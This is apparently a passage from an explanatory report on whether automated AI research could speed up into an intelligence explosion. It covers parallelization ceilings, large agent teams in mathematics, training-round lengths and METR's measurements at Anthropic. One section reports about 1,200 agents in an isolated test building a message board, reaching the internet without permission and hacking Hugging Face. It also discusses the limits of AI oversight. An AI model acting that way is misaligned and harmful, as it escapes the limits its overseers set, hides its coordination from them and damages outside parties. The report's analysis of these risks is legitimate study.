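Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks the usual models are too optimistic about very large workforces. If λ is constant, even a small λ lets progress go arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. Trammell (2026) gives the example of a robot factory in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, which summarises his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many of the tests at once, but they would have to build it first.

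Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and includes in it everything that helps people or AI systems divide up research and put the results back together. His central assumption is:

effective research input = the smaller of (the input available, the input that current parallelization technology can use)

This ceiling is finite at any given moment, but better technology can raise it. Whether AI research can keep accelerating then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. The table shows this relationship for λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 (β measures how quickly research gets harder), assuming that the number of AI researchers doubles whenever software efficiency doubles and that the company has already reached the ceiling.

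| Growth of the ceiling each time efficiency doubles | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold or more | 87% | Progress accelerates as in the standard model |
| 1.8-fold | 93% | Progress accelerates more slowly |
| 1.59-fold | 100% | Growth stays exponential |
| 1.3-fold | 113% | Progress slows down |

The first three rows correspond to the three cases that Trammell distinguishes, and the fourth follows from the same equation.

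For models with a constant λ, this means that an *r* above 1 is necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient. Forecasters would also need to know how quickly parallelization technology improves, and they can't learn much about that from past progress. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually limited technology more than the difficulty of using them all at once. If so, the ceiling has had little effect on the data used to estimate *r*.

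The ceiling's starting height also matters. Trammell expects that replacing people with AI could raise it a great deal at once. Suppose a company could at first use 100 times as many AI researchers as it has, and the ceiling then rose 1.59-fold with each doubling of software efficiency. The workforce would reach the ceiling only after about 20 doublings, when the software was about a million times more efficient. So a ceiling that would eventually end the acceleration could still take effect too late to prevent a very large explosion. Trammell himself concludes only that the ceiling helps determine whether and when an explosion happens.

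He proposes measuring it by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed period. Researchers would record the group size at which extra agents began mostly to duplicate work, and how much that size increased with better coordination tools. With 100 times as many agents, progress should be 16 times faster if λ is 0.6 and four times faster if it is 0.3. The amount of compute each agent has for experiments would need to stay the same as the group grew, since otherwise a shortage of chips would look like a failure of coordination.

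The history of the contest might also help. Different teams could have found the winning improvements at the same time if those improvements work independently, but extra teams would not have helped much if each improvement works only when it builds on the previous one.

### Lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, researcher Nathan Lambert argues that AI will become central to its own development without causing a rapid takeoff. An explosion requires each model to bring larger improvements than the last, without growing losses. Lambert expects losses to grow as companies add agents and compute, making progress look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

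He thinks it will be nearly impossible to channel 10,000 AI workers into one problem, partly because copies of similar models tend to come up with similar solutions. A standard result in statistics shows how much this similarity can limit the benefit of adding workers. If the errors in any two agents' estimates have a correlation of 0.1, then averaging the estimates of 1,000 agents is about as accurate as averaging those of 10 independent agents. A million agents would do hardly any better. If the correlation fell to 0.01, the limit would rise from 10 independent agents to 100, so once there are many agents, making them more varied can improve accuracy far more than adding others.

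Agents also need useful tasks. Lambert says that a researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, and that some people can get more out of 30 or 40. But few could think of 300 to 400 tasks a day, and he expects AI managers to have the same problem. He also says that agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. In his view, over 90 percent of the challenge in the later stages of training a model is in getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance.

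The limit on tasks may be less serious for AI than for people, because a company can add AI managers as easily as AI workers. If each manager directs ten others, 10,000 agents need 1,111 managers, an overhead of 11 percent. The bigger risk is that information gets lost between the layers. AI copies have advantages here because, as Trammell notes, a new copy can start with everything the others know, without years of education, and can read all their code and experiment logs. Forethought suggests that copies might even share their internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs, instead of putting everything into words. It guesses that better coordination could be worth a factor of three to ten.

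AI researchers also won't leave to found a competitor. Developers could eventually make them more varied than any human team by training them differently, though at present they are much less varied. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. These advantages are in some tension, because the similarity that helps copies understand each other also leads them to make the same mistakes.

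A company could also make each researcher faster instead of adding more. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that insights must come one after another, so extra agents don't help find new architectures or training methods. But an AI that thinks 100 times faster than a person could have a year's worth of insights in under four days. So even if the paper is right, AI research could become very fast, provided experiments kept pace. The claim that extra agents don't help with insight also seems too strong, because different groups can explore different ideas at the same time. In 2026, this worked on a very hard problem.

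### Ten thousand agents on one problem

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI set a large system of agents to work on the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous questions in mathematics. One is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down and produce infinite speeds. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents worked in groups and could message others in their group. Some groups tried to prove that the equations can break down, and others tried to prove that they can't.

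Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other problems and gave them this solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect and share each group's best ideas. A group of about 10,000 agents found the answer 88 hours after the first agents started. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

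The agents sent 2.7 million messages while writing about 130 billion tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. Each of the 10,000 agents sent about three messages an hour. They evidently spent most of their effort on their own work rather than discussion. This is good evidence that it is possible to usefully direct 10,000 agents at one problem.

It doesn't reveal λ, however. A team of 1,000 might have needed 900 hours or 100. The Navier–Stokes run used over 170 times as many agent-hours as the earlier solution, but the problems differ in difficulty, so comparing them doesn't reveal λ either. People also did some of the coordinating by deciding which problem looked promising and when to combine the groups' ideas.

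The other large project of that summer was to *formalize* a proof that mathematicians already had, which means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude did this in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Dozens of agents worked in parallel. According to the company's technical report, people sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

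The agents' first attempts to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem went badly. According to 华尔街见闻's *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*, a Chinese news report, they lost track of the project as it grew, and their early work made up only about 7 percent of the final code, excluding boilerplate. The turning point was a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that helped build it, says the platform links all the theorems in one tree, where agents can see which theorems have been proved, which ones depend on them, and what still needs work.

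Prove2Me is a clear example of parallelization technology, and its effect suggests that the ceiling can rise quickly. In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reported that a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced the proof with general tools and a shared database. A bigger team is evidence of a higher ceiling only if the extra agents did useful work. Researchers could test this by giving teams of different sizes the same model and tools.

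### Why an automatic checker helps

Lean makes it much easier for agents to work together. An agent can use another agent's theorem without reading the proof or trusting whoever wrote it. The theorem's statement specifies exactly what the agent may rely on, and no later discovery will overturn it. Agents can therefore combine thousands of pieces of work even if none of them understands the whole.

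Some checking is still needed with Lean. It verifies that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended, so the Anthropic agents also checked each other's statements.

Findings in AI research are much harder to combine. Two changes that each make training 5 percent more efficient may add up to a gain of only 6 percent, or make training unstable. A result may also be due to luck, and if thousands of agents built on each other's results without repeating the experiments, false findings would spread.

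The gains from a team also depend on how much of the work has to happen in sequence. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* compared five ways of organising agents, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams could do far better than a single agent on tasks they could split up. On more sequential tasks, the gains often shrank, and some teams did worse than a single agent.

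For these reasons, the Fermat project is weak evidence about open-ended research. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, similarly says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that the project shows what formalization can now do but reveals nothing about mathematics.

The Navier–Stokes result is more relevant, because the agents had to discover the argument themselves. Another model then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean. But the agents had a precisely stated question and didn't have to wait for experiments on large models. Very large teams will probably be most useful at first in the parts of AI research with quick, reliable tests.

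### Limits that people choose

AI agents can also coordinate when nobody wants them to. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. The incident suggests that agents can coordinate fairly easily, and it gives people a strong reason to slow them down.

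Close human supervision of such large teams would be slow. Someone who read one message every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need more than 900 working days to read the messages from the Navier–Stokes run alone. Companies can have people read a sample and let AI monitor the rest, but Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem.

People also decide which projects get chips. Lambert doubts that companies would hand AI systems billions of dollars' worth of compute to run experiments from start to finish, though he considers this kind of internal politics a fairly small obstacle.

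OpenAI has paused some of its research for safety reasons. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, in the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release to the public.

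The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. One-off delays like these postpone an explosion without weakening it. The reviews could matter more because they recur with every model. Only the first review directly delays the software loop, since a company can use a model for its own research without releasing it. If that review took two weeks, it would add about 8 percent to a six-month round of improvement but double the length of a two-week round. If finished models were waiting for approval while researchers were ready to use them, that would be a sign that reviews had become the bottleneck.

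Competition makes such limits hard to keep. Chan and colleagues expect the automation of AI research to give a company a major advantage over its rivals. Suppose two companies are level and one of them pauses for a month. If software efficiency doubles every six months, the other gains a 12 percent lead. If it doubles every month, the other becomes twice as efficient. A company that pauses alone therefore falls further behind as progress accelerates, so companies will be most tempted to skip a review when progress is fastest.

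An agreement between companies or states to slow down together would remove much of this pressure. But each side would need to know that the others were complying, and Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing. States have another reason for distrust, because a rival might use an explosion to turn a small military lead into a decisive one. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to constrain an explosion, since it would move faster than normal policymaking.

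OpenAI acknowledged in its Navier–Stokes announcement that keeping AI under control "may require more deliberate choices about the pace of progress". But the announcement also shows how strong the pressure to move quickly can be, since the company launched its agents on the day it heard rumours that someone else had solved two of the problems.

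## How short can one round of improvement become?

Even a company in a hurry has to train a new model before using it. Ord calls the time between an AI system and the successor it helps to build the *generation time*. A long generation time limits how often one gain can lead to the next, though the gains can still be large.

### The steps of one round

In each round of improvement, researchers propose changes, try them in experiments, train a new model, test it and put it to work.

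| Step | How long it takes now | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a change and write the code | Hours to days for many tasks | Faster thinking |
| Run experiments | Minutes to weeks, depending on size | Fewer or smaller experiments, more chips |
| Train the new model | Three months or more at the frontier | More efficient training, more chips |
| Test the model | Little public data | Automated tests, shorter safety reviews |
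| Use it inside the company | Starts almost immediately | Little left to gain |

Faster thinking mainly helps with the first step, where AI has already helped a lot. METR cites Anthropic's report that Anthropic contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

Suppose a round takes 240 days, with 60 for ideas and code, 60 for experiments, 90 for training and 30 for testing. AI researchers that think a hundred times faster than people would finish the ideas and code in less than a day, but the round would still take about 181 days. If they also needed only half as many experiments, it would take about 151 days, and training would make up 60 percent of that.

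The time between releases is a poor measure of generation time, because a company can work on several models at once. If each model takes six months to build and the company starts one every month, it can release a new model every month. But it still takes six months for an improvement in today's model to lead to a better successor.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the power-law growth equation used earlier for diminishing returns, growth that keeps accelerating always reaches infinity in finite time. Its graph has a vertical asymptote, a date before which the curve passes every finite height. Ord shows that accelerating growth doesn't have to behave like this. His simplest example is:

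dA/dt = A · log A

Here *A* is the capability or efficiency of AI. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that *A*'s growth rate is log *A*, which rises as *A* rises, so growth is faster than exponential. This growth rate is also the rate at which log *A* increases, so log *A* grows exponentially and *A* grows double exponentially. If log *A* doubles every year, *A* goes from 10 to 100 in the first year, to 10,000 in the second, and to 100 million in the third.

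Adding up the doubling times shows why *A* never reaches infinity under A · log A growth. Under an accelerating power law, successive doublings might take 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a month, and so on, so infinitely many fit into two months. Under A · log A, they take roughly 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a month. These times also shrink, but their sum grows without limit, so *A* is still finite on any given date.

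This isn't very reassuring in itself, because about 90,000 of those doublings would fit into the first year, and a real system would hit physical limits long before then. Ord also admits that few equations lie between exponential growth and growth with an asymptote. A · log A could apply if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each contributed slightly more as their number grew, because they learned from each other's work. But duplicated work or increasing difficulty could easily break this pattern.

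### Why the rounds have to shrink

Ord's more important argument is about generation time. The equations above assume that each improvement speeds up research instantly. If AI improves in rounds, the equation becomes:

A after the round = A before the round + f(A)

The function *f* gives the size of the improvement in each round. Suppose *f*(*A*) is *A*², *A* starts at 1 and a round takes 90 days. The continuous version of this equation, d*A*/d*t* = *A*² with *t* measured in rounds, would reach infinity after 90 days. With discrete rounds, *A* has only doubled to 2 by then. It then grows to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after 15 months, about 3.3 million. Each gain is finite, and if rounds have a fixed or minimum length, only a finite number fit into any finite period. *A* therefore cannot have an asymptote at a finite time, however large the gain per round.

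Ord proves that when *A* grows in rounds, it reaches infinity in finite time only if the rounds' lengths add up to a finite total and *A* grows without limit. If the first round takes a month, the second half a month, the third a third of a month, and so on, the total time is infinite, so even enormous gains per round don't take *A* to infinity in finite time. If the *n*th round instead takes 1/n^1.01 months, the total is about 100 months, and *A* reaches infinity in that time even if the *n*th round adds only 1/n to it.

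A forecaster who tracks only how long *A* takes to double could miss that the rounds are not getting shorter. In the A² example, the doubling time falls from 90 days in the first round to about 8 in the fifth, but every round still takes 90 days.

For a more realistic example, suppose the first round takes 90 days and each later round takes half as long as the one before (45 days, 22.5 days and so on). Infinitely many rounds would then fit into 180 days. But if no round can take less than 10 days, the fifth round and all later ones take 10 days each. The table shows the effect of different minimum round lengths if every round doubles the efficiency of AI software.

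| Shortest possible round | Rounds completed in the first year | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4 | 16-fold |
| 30 days | 9 | 512-fold |
| 10 days | 23 | 8.4-million-fold |
| No minimum | Infinitely many within 180 days | Unlimited |

Assuming a doubling per round is generous for the shorter rounds, since researchers would have to achieve in 10 days what first took them 90. The example still shows that a minimum round length can rule out infinite growth while allowing enormous growth.

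Ord thinks such a minimum is likely. He describes a path in which AI first improves exponentially at the pace of human research, then accelerates as automation shortens the rounds. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, and eventually levels off. Some rounds can already take only seconds, such as when an AI redesigns its scaffold, the software that connects it to tools and organises its work. But Ord expects the gains from such redesigns to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

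Growth can be dangerously fast even without an asymptote. If AI made progress ten times faster and never accelerated it further, a year would bring a decade's worth of advances. Long rounds with large gains are also dangerous, because each new model could be far more capable than the last, leaving society little chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

An asymptote doesn't always mean unlimited intelligence. For example, an AI that makes a mistake in 1 percent of tasks completes about 100 tasks per mistake. If it becomes perfectly reliable at those tasks, this number goes to infinity, but the AI may still be unable to do harder ones. Switching between *A* and log *A* can't create or remove an asymptote, so the choice of scale matters less for whether there is an asymptote than for whether growth is accelerating.

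A limited period of data cannot confirm an approaching asymptote unless we assume a particular equation. Monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20, then 30 looks explosive, but *A* would stay finite forever if that pattern continued. Ord suggests also looking at how quickly and how far generation times can fall.

### Shorter training runs

Epoch AI found in 2025 that the training time of frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. But a run is only worth continuing for so long, because chips and algorithms improve while it is under way. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) calculated that a run of more than 14 to 15 months would do worse than one that started later with better technology. Epoch AI's newer estimate of the maximum worthwhile length is about nine months.

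A simple formula explains the new estimate. If better algorithms and chips together raise the value of a day's training at a continuous rate *g*, the best length for a run is 1/g. Epoch AI has algorithms improving threefold a year and the computing power that a dollar buys improving 1.35-fold. This gives:

g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4 per year

The best length is then 1/1.4 of a year, or about 8.6 months.

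By the same formula, faster progress shortens the best run length. If algorithms improved ten times faster, it would fall to about a month. The table shows effective training compute, relative to a three-month run, for runs that end on the same day and have the same chip budget.

| Length of run | At today's pace | With algorithms improving ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 1 |
| 1 month | 0.42 | 2.2 |
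| 10 days | 0.15 | 1.4 |

At today's pace of progress, cutting a training run from three months to one reduces its effective compute by more than half, so the model would be noticeably worse. With much faster progress, the one-month run produces the better model, because it can start two months later with far better algorithms. This is a good reason to doubt that runs would stay at three months during an intelligence explosion, although the calculation leaves out the time needed to prepare and test each model.

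A company could also finish sooner by putting more of its chips into the run. Epoch AI estimates that final runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. At that share, all of the company's R&D chips together could have done the year's final runs in about five weeks. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month* that one Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do 23 runs as large as GPT-4's in a month. If the whole site could work on one such run, the run would take about 31 hours, compared with 90 to 100 days for the original.

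But Lee's figure is for separate runs done side by side, and speeding up a single run is harder. Training updates the model many times, and each update starts from the result of the one before, so beyond some point adding chips saves little time. Companies have also tended to use extra computing power to train bigger models rather than to finish sooner.

### Spending efficiency on speed

A company that doubles its training efficiency can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this choice to estimate how much training time would slow an intelligence explosion.

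Suppose software efficiency has to double five times before research goes twice as fast. Halving the length of a whole round also requires halving the training time, which takes a sixth doubling. Progress still accelerates, but each twofold speed-up takes about 20 percent more software progress. The effect is larger if progress would otherwise accelerate very sharply. If one doubling were enough to double the pace of research, retraining would raise the requirement to two.

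This estimate assumes that companies gradually shorten their runs as research speeds up. The delay is longer if full automation arrives suddenly while runs are still long. Forethought also simulated this case, with half the compute going to research and half to continually retraining the AI. The table shows how many months the simulated AI takes to reach infinite capability.

| Doublings needed for research to go twice as fast | No retraining needed | Initial run of 30 days | Initial run of 100 days |
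|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

If the initial training run takes 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long. Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs get shorter beforehand or improvements that don't require retraining are large.

The simulation can reach infinity only because its AI improves continuously, without waiting for a round to end. Ord's result would rule out reaching infinity if each round had a minimum length. The months in the table are therefore more useful for comparing the delays than for predicting when an explosion would end. The 100-day case seems closer to the present than the gradual one, because runs were still getting longer when Epoch AI measured them, though companies may have had little reason to shorten them yet.

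### Improving the same model again

A company can avoid some of the wait by improving a model it already has. After the initial training on large amounts of text, called pretraining, developers train the model further, for example by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. They can repeat this post-training without repeating pretraining.

According to the newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model, so 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. That is much longer than a typical pretraining run. But OpenAI was having problems with pretraining during this period, so it may not have relied on post-training entirely by choice.

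Companies also achieved these gains without increasing their spending on compute any faster than before. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the length of tasks that AI can complete, estimates that two years of faster progress left models able to handle tasks about ten times longer than they otherwise could have. The author nevertheless expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

Part of this speed may be hard to repeat. If reinforcement learning goes from 1 percent of training compute to 50 percent, its compute grows 50-fold without any new chips. After that, it can at most double. Further gains then have to come from better methods or more chips, unless a new technique starts with a small share of compute and can be scaled up in the same way.

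Post-training takes time too. If each attempt at a task takes 500,000 tokens, as in Mechanize's calculation, a model that writes 100 tokens a second needs about 83 minutes per attempt. If training requires 1,000 updates, and each can start only after new attempts finish, it takes about 58 days no matter how many attempts run in parallel. Developers can shorten this by training on attempts that a slightly older version of the model began, but the model may then learn less from each one. Faster chips and shorter attempts would also reduce the time.

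Chan and colleagues considered two ways around long training runs, repeated post-training and more efficient training, but could not tell how far either can go. The OpenAI example shows that one base model can support a long series of improvements, but it doesn't show whether that would still be true if researchers found those improvements ten times faster.

Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Companies may resist publishing these details. When METR examined Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

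Even without public figures, a company could tell whether training time was slowing its research. If it were, a growing number of tested improvements would be waiting for the next run, and each new model would bring a bigger gain while the time between runs stayed the same. Shortening a run would then speed up later research more than adding AI researchers would.

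## What do measurements inside AI companies show?

AI companies use new models for their own research before the public sees them, and they never release some models. Outsiders therefore get a late and incomplete picture of how fast AI is improving. In 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published some internal figures. Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up considerably, but people disagree about how much of the speedup was due to AI, and the figures are little help in predicting which constraint will limit progress next.

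### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their combined time equaled about two and a half full-time jobs. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased Anthropic models, though METR did not try those models itself. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and accepts no pay for evaluations, but that AI companies give it free use of their models.

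Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3x or 3x.

The main publishable evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty, and it estimates both from all the scores together. This puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this scale 1.9 times as fast as before.

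| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Main analysis before Anthropic's latest unreleased models | About 1.7 |
| Other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The 95 percent interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only errors in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing the assumptions about task difficulty, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

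Such assumptions matter most when models get nearly everything right. In a typical model of test scores, the gain in ability that raises a score from 50 to 73 percent on a hard benchmark raises it only from 95 to 98 percent on an easy one. A few badly written questions could hide the second gain. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for research are getting harder to measure.

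METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may be because earlier scores for Anthropic's models were too low, or because other developers tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, raises the possibility that Anthropic instead optimises more heavily for its own internal benchmarks.

According to the same analysis, Mythos Preview may simply have been a bigger model than its predecessors, in which case the jump in scores could be temporary. That explanation was reasonable given the models the public had seen, but it fits less well with the later, unreleased models, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, credits with raising the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI.) On the other hand, Anthropic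 may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would exaggerate the change.

Every estimate in the table is above 1, so some acceleration is likely, but the index can't show what caused it. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models. A new training method can cause such an acceleration even if people do all the research.

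### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main factor by October 2026.

The public can't check this second step, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and they now try far more of them.

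Researchers who try more experiments need more compute to run them. Building on this point, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that AI accounts for less than 50 percent of that acceleration. He starts from Greenblatt's formula, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, and considers what a sensible company would do if AI doubled its researchers' productivity. Each extra chip would be more useful than before, because there would be more good ideas to test on it. If the price per chip stays the same however many the company uses, it should keep adding chips until its research compute has doubled too.

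The table shows the pace of software progress in each case.

| | Research compute unchanged | Research compute doubled |
|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 1 | 1.37 |
| AI makes researchers twice as productive | 1.46 | 2 |

The two effects multiply to produce a doubling (1.46 × 1.37 = 2). On a logarithmic scale, 55 percent of the doubling comes from AI's help and 45 percent from the added compute. Applying this split to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to research compute, leaving 20 percent unexplained.

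Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives and has no direct measurement of it. Research compute was also growing quickly before October 2025, so only growth beyond the old trend can explain an acceleration. The cost per chip also depends on how many chips a company uses. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, lists this as the post's main weakness. Chips for research must be bought or taken from training or from serving customers, and Anthropic was already short of capacity in April 2026.

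However, AI's share reaches METR's figure of 80 percent only if the cost rises very steeply, with each doubling of research compute making the next chip about two and a half times as expensive. Anthropic would then have expanded its research compute by less than a third as much, on a logarithmic scale, as Tadepalli expects. He finds it hard to believe that a company that presumably thinks about its compute all the time would respond so little.

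### Should the extra compute count as AI's effect?

METR may have credited AI with the extra compute on purpose, because the chips became worth adding only once AI had made researchers more productive. Tadepalli considers this a charitable reading of the 80 percent figure. Whether the extra compute should count as AI's contribution depends on what the figure is used for.

Suppose AI stopped helping in the example above. If the company left the added chips in research, the pace would fall from 2 to 1.37. But those chips would no longer be worth their cost there, so the company would eventually move them and the pace would return to 1. By this method, AI caused the whole doubling. The method is sensible for someone who wants to know what happens when AI improves and companies can respond.

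If AI keeps helping but a law freezes research compute at its old level, the pace falls to 1.46. Tadepalli argues that his result makes limits on research compute look more effective.

The second comparison is also the relevant one for a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of hardware is fixed. A company can double research's share of its chips from 30 to 60 percent, but it can't double that share again. If much of Anthropic's acceleration came from moving chips into research, further AI progress will bring less acceleration unless the company keeps buying hardware. METR's 80 percent could therefore be accurate for the past year and still overstate what AI could do on a fixed stock of chips.

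The same uncertainty affects estimates of how much faster individual researchers have become. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that they must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps:

1. AI improves through better software and through more training compute. If each normally supplies half of the progress and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software normally supplies two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough.
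2. Software progress needs experiments as well as researchers. If both matter equally and experimental compute grows no faster than before, a threefold speed-up takes nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

Cotra estimates, after allowing for uncertainty in each step, that AI would be as useful as letting every researcher do everything roughly ten times faster. Anthropic's staff gave an average answer of about twelve times in informal Slack polls.

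The match is less impressive than it looks. If research compute grew in step with productivity, as Tadepalli expects, the second step would require only three times the labour instead of nine. The poll is also very loose evidence, as METR acknowledges, since staff voted with emoji reactions. People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In a METR (2025) experiment with early-2025 tools, software developers thought AI was speeding them up, but their tasks took 19 percent longer with it. Today's models are far better, so that result doesn't imply that AI slows Anthropic's staff down, but it is a good reason not to rely on their impressions.

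### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

These percentages matter in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold requires that capabilities be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI automating research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

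In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in its public Risk Report that AI was making its research significantly faster. According to Benzinga (2026), the company did not yet believe that AI had doubled its research speed, but it had lowered its confidence in that judgement because its most concrete tests were saturating. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of the report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic thought its own central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

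METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra reads the later assessment as showing that Anthropic has now crossed it. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

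The first condition looks close to met on METR's central estimate. Whether the second is met depends on how the dispute with Tadepalli is resolved. If much of the speed-up came from faster growth in research compute, it also matters whether compute that AI made worthwhile counts as another input. A threshold meant to warn of a feedback loop should probably count that compute as part of the loop, because faster progress is equally dangerous either way.

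METR had found much weaker evidence in Anthropic's February Risk Report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic's counting of one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that the argument did not account for a large acceleration before full automation. METR still agreed that the model posed very little risk of this kind, based on METR's own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a key field of research.

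### What METR found about bottlenecks

METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would clearly prevent progress from accelerating further over the next year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) cites this finding as one reason the assessment is significant. But Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks, METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, and several intermediate measures.

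METR expected no significant bottleneck from experimental compute within twelve months. But one of the researchers it interviewed described the team as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", with writing code no longer a limit. Both can be true if Anthropic can keep adding research compute, which is Tadepalli's interpretation. If so, METR's finding depends on a growing supply of chips and doesn't show whether research could accelerate without one.

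According to the assessment, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic therefore still needs people, yet its progress has roughly doubled in speed. We would expect this from Amdahl's law, since research can go twice as fast while people still do a large part of the work. Relying on people would be a much greater obstacle to a tenfold speed-up.

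A year is also a short horizon, because a company can draw on spare chips or easily collected data for that long before the supply of new chips or data limits its progress.

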